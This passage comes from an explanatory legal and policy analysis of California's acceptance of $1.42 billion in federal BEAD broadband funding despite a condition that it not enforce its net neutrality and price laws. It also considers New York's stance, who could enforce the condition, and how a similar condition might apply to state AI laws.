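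The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which runs BEAD for the state, voted on 17 September to let its staff carry out the plan. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, argued that Governor Gavin Newsom could still tell the commission not to sign (Johnson, 2026, *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband*). By late October, consumer advocates were urging Newsom to reject the money (Keith, 2026, *Newsom Urged to Reject $1.4 Billion from BEAD over Net Neutrality*).

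Van Schewick thought California could get the money and keep its laws if it challenged the condition in court before signing. She gave two examples of what the state stood to lose. When its net neutrality law became enforceable, AT&T and Verizon stopped exempting their own video apps from customers' data caps, an exemption rival apps had not received. In January 2026, the CPUC had approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier on condition that the merged company offer low-income customers a $20 monthly plan, which could save them up to $30 a month. If California signed, it could no longer enforce that requirement.

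Public Knowledge estimated that accepting the term could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040, more than 11 times the value of the grant. Johnson (2026), in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, reports the total but not the method. Over 14 years, $16 billion is about $1.1 billion a year. If each affected household lost savings of $30 a month for the whole period, it would take about 3.2 million households to reach that total.

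Van Schewick says that 5.8 million households qualify for Verizon's plan, but that is roughly the number of low-income households in the whole state, and many of them probably cannot buy home internet from Verizon. A state report found that a proposed $15 plan could save households over $1 billion a year if nearly every low-income household signed up, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California’s $15 Broadband Proposal Could Save Households $1B Annually, State Report Finds*. The $16 billion is therefore best treated as an upper limit that would require very high enrollment in discounted plans.

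Refusing the grant would have delayed decent service for about 270,000 homes and businesses, and NTIA could eventually have given California's money to other states.

On 2 November, the Monday after the deadline, the CPUC accepted the award in a letter that also set out its objections. According to the Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026), the commission wrote that accepting did not mean agreeing to neglect its mandatory legal duties, which it had no power to waive. It also said that it could not bind the other California authorities that enforce state law, and that it would sign agreements with internet providers only once the disagreements were resolved and other conditions were met.

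The commission also called the terms vague. Neenan reported that it wanted to keep enforcing both net neutrality and its "carrier of last resort" rules, which require a phone company to serve anyone in its area who asks.

NTIA replied that "the terms and conditions of the award constitute the entire agreement", so the letter had changed nothing.

### New York and other states

California was the last state to accept BEAD money, so every other state with a net neutrality or price law had already accepted it. New York's Affordable Broadband Act caps what large providers can charge low-income households at $20 a month. Governor Kathy Hochul promoted both BEAD and the price law in a press release on 27 April 2026.

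Within days, NTIA appears to have begun sending internet providers a memo, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*. In the memo, *BEAD Subgrantees* (2026), the agency told companies not to sign any grant agreement that left out or changed the required promise. New York's broadband office said it had not yet signed its agreements and that all providers must obey state law, including the price law. In effect, New York took much the same position as California did six months later, but with less publicity.

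No state appears to have sued over Condition 50. The Dispute Index's timeline, which runs to early November 2026, lists no lawsuit by California or anyone else.

### Can a state take the money and reject a term?

A state probably cannot remove a term just by objecting to it in a letter. Under ordinary contract law, a reply that changes an offer's terms is a new offer, which the other side may refuse. NTIA made clear that it did not accept California's changes. Van Schewick told the news site Ars Technica that the letter preserves California's arguments without altering the award, according to The Dispute Index. The protest still makes it harder for NTIA to claim that the state knowingly gave up its objections.

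Some of those objections could remain open to a state that did not protest. If Congress did not authorise NTIA to demand the promise, a state's signature cannot give it that authority. In New York v. United States, the Supreme Court similarly said that state officials' consent does not let Congress exceed its constitutional powers.

California can draw two further arguments from the grant terms. They rank the BEAD statute above Condition 50 if the two conflict, and another clause requires the state to comply with applicable state laws. NTIA could answer that the terms call for reading their provisions together where possible, and that a specific promise about broadband rules overrides a general duty to obey state law. It could also point out that states must meet its separate requirements on construction permits only as far as state law allows. Condition 50 has no such exception, which suggests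 that NTIA left it out on purpose.

California may also be right that the CPUC could not lawfully make this promise. The highway conditions pressed legislatures to change their own laws, usually by a public vote. Condition 50 leaves the laws in place but has an official give up their enforcement for more than a decade. State law determines whether a governor or commission can do that without the legislature, so the answer may differ between states.

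California would have a weak coercion argument, because the $1.42 billion would arrive over several years and is less than half of one percent of the state's annual budget of more than $300 billion. The challenge to NTIA's statutory authority is more promising, but California is in a worse position to bring it than it was in October. Now that the state has accepted the award, the government could argue that the dispute is about a contract and belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. The states that defeated the Transportation Department's immigration condition sued before signing. The BEAD statute also restricts court review of NTIA's decisions.

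### Who could enforce the promise

NTIA has the most leverage before the state spends the money. Under the general rules for federal grants, an agency can hold back payments, refuse to cover costs, or suspend or end an award when a recipient breaks its terms. NTIA has warned that leaving the promise out of an agreement with a provider puts both the provider's grant and the state's award at risk.

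California's plan to delay those agreements may therefore force a decision in the dispute. NTIA requires states to finalise them within six months of the approval date in the award notice. If that date is 31 August, California has until the end of February 2027. It could sign with the required promise and lose much of the benefit of its protest, omit the promise and risk the award, or ask for more time. NTIA also has a reason to compromise, since ending the award would leave hundreds of thousands of people without the service BEAD is supposed to provide.

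Internet providers could enforce the promise too. NTIA requires each state to copy a version of it word for word into every agreement, and describes the result as "an enforceable contractual right". This version is wider than the state's own commitment to NTIA because it expressly binds the state's agencies and subdivisions, which would include cities and counties.

If California signed such an agreement with Comcast and then, in 2030, fined the company for slowing a rival's video service, Comcast could cite the contract in its defence without NTIA's help. A later president who favoured net neutrality could stop NTIA from enforcing Condition 50, but could not simply cancel Comcast's contract with California.

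Private enforcement could also give states a way to challenge the condition. If Comcast relied on the promise in a state court, California could argue that NTIA had no authority to require it. The court might then rule on that argument, even though the BEAD statute makes it hard to challenge NTIA directly.

### A similar term for AI laws

The AI terms could likewise require states to promise not to enforce current or future state AI laws for many years. Many states would probably sign, since even California and New York, which had strong reasons to refuse Condition 50, accepted the money and argued about the promise afterwards. The withdrawn California price bill is some evidence that a threat to BEAD funding can stop legislation before anyone tests it in court.

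But states would have less to lose by refusing an AI term, because Condition 50 applies to money for building networks, whereas the AI order targets the money left over. The Markup's *Trump orders crackdown on state AI regulation* (2025) described California's potential $1.8 billion as at stake, but the state's $1.42 billion award leaves only about $440 million of its allocation, and the new construction round may use up some of that.

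An AI term would also be harder to defend. Net neutrality and price rules apply to the companies building BEAD networks, so they could plausibly affect whether those companies finish the networks. Most state AI laws apply to other businesses, and the BEAD statute has no sentence about AI comparable to the one about broadband prices. An AI term would therefore have little chance if a court struck down Condition 50, and it could still be unlawful if the court upheld the condition.

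Private enforcement would not transfer easily either. A promise in an agreement with Comcast would not give OpenAI any rights unless NTIA wrote it to benefit companies outside the programme. If NTIA copied the current wording, which covers funded providers and their affiliates, Amazon could use the promise to protect its AI business because its satellite service has a BEAD grant. AI developers without BEAD grants would still have to follow state law.

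The AI order may not let a state accept leftover BEAD money under protest, because a state on the Commerce Department's list would be denied that money. The state could sue over the denial, and the government would find it harder to call that suit a contract dispute. The order offers states a non-enforcement agreement only for other discretionary grants. For those grants, a state could try accepting under protest, as California did with Condition 50, and would face the same question of whether its protest had any effect.
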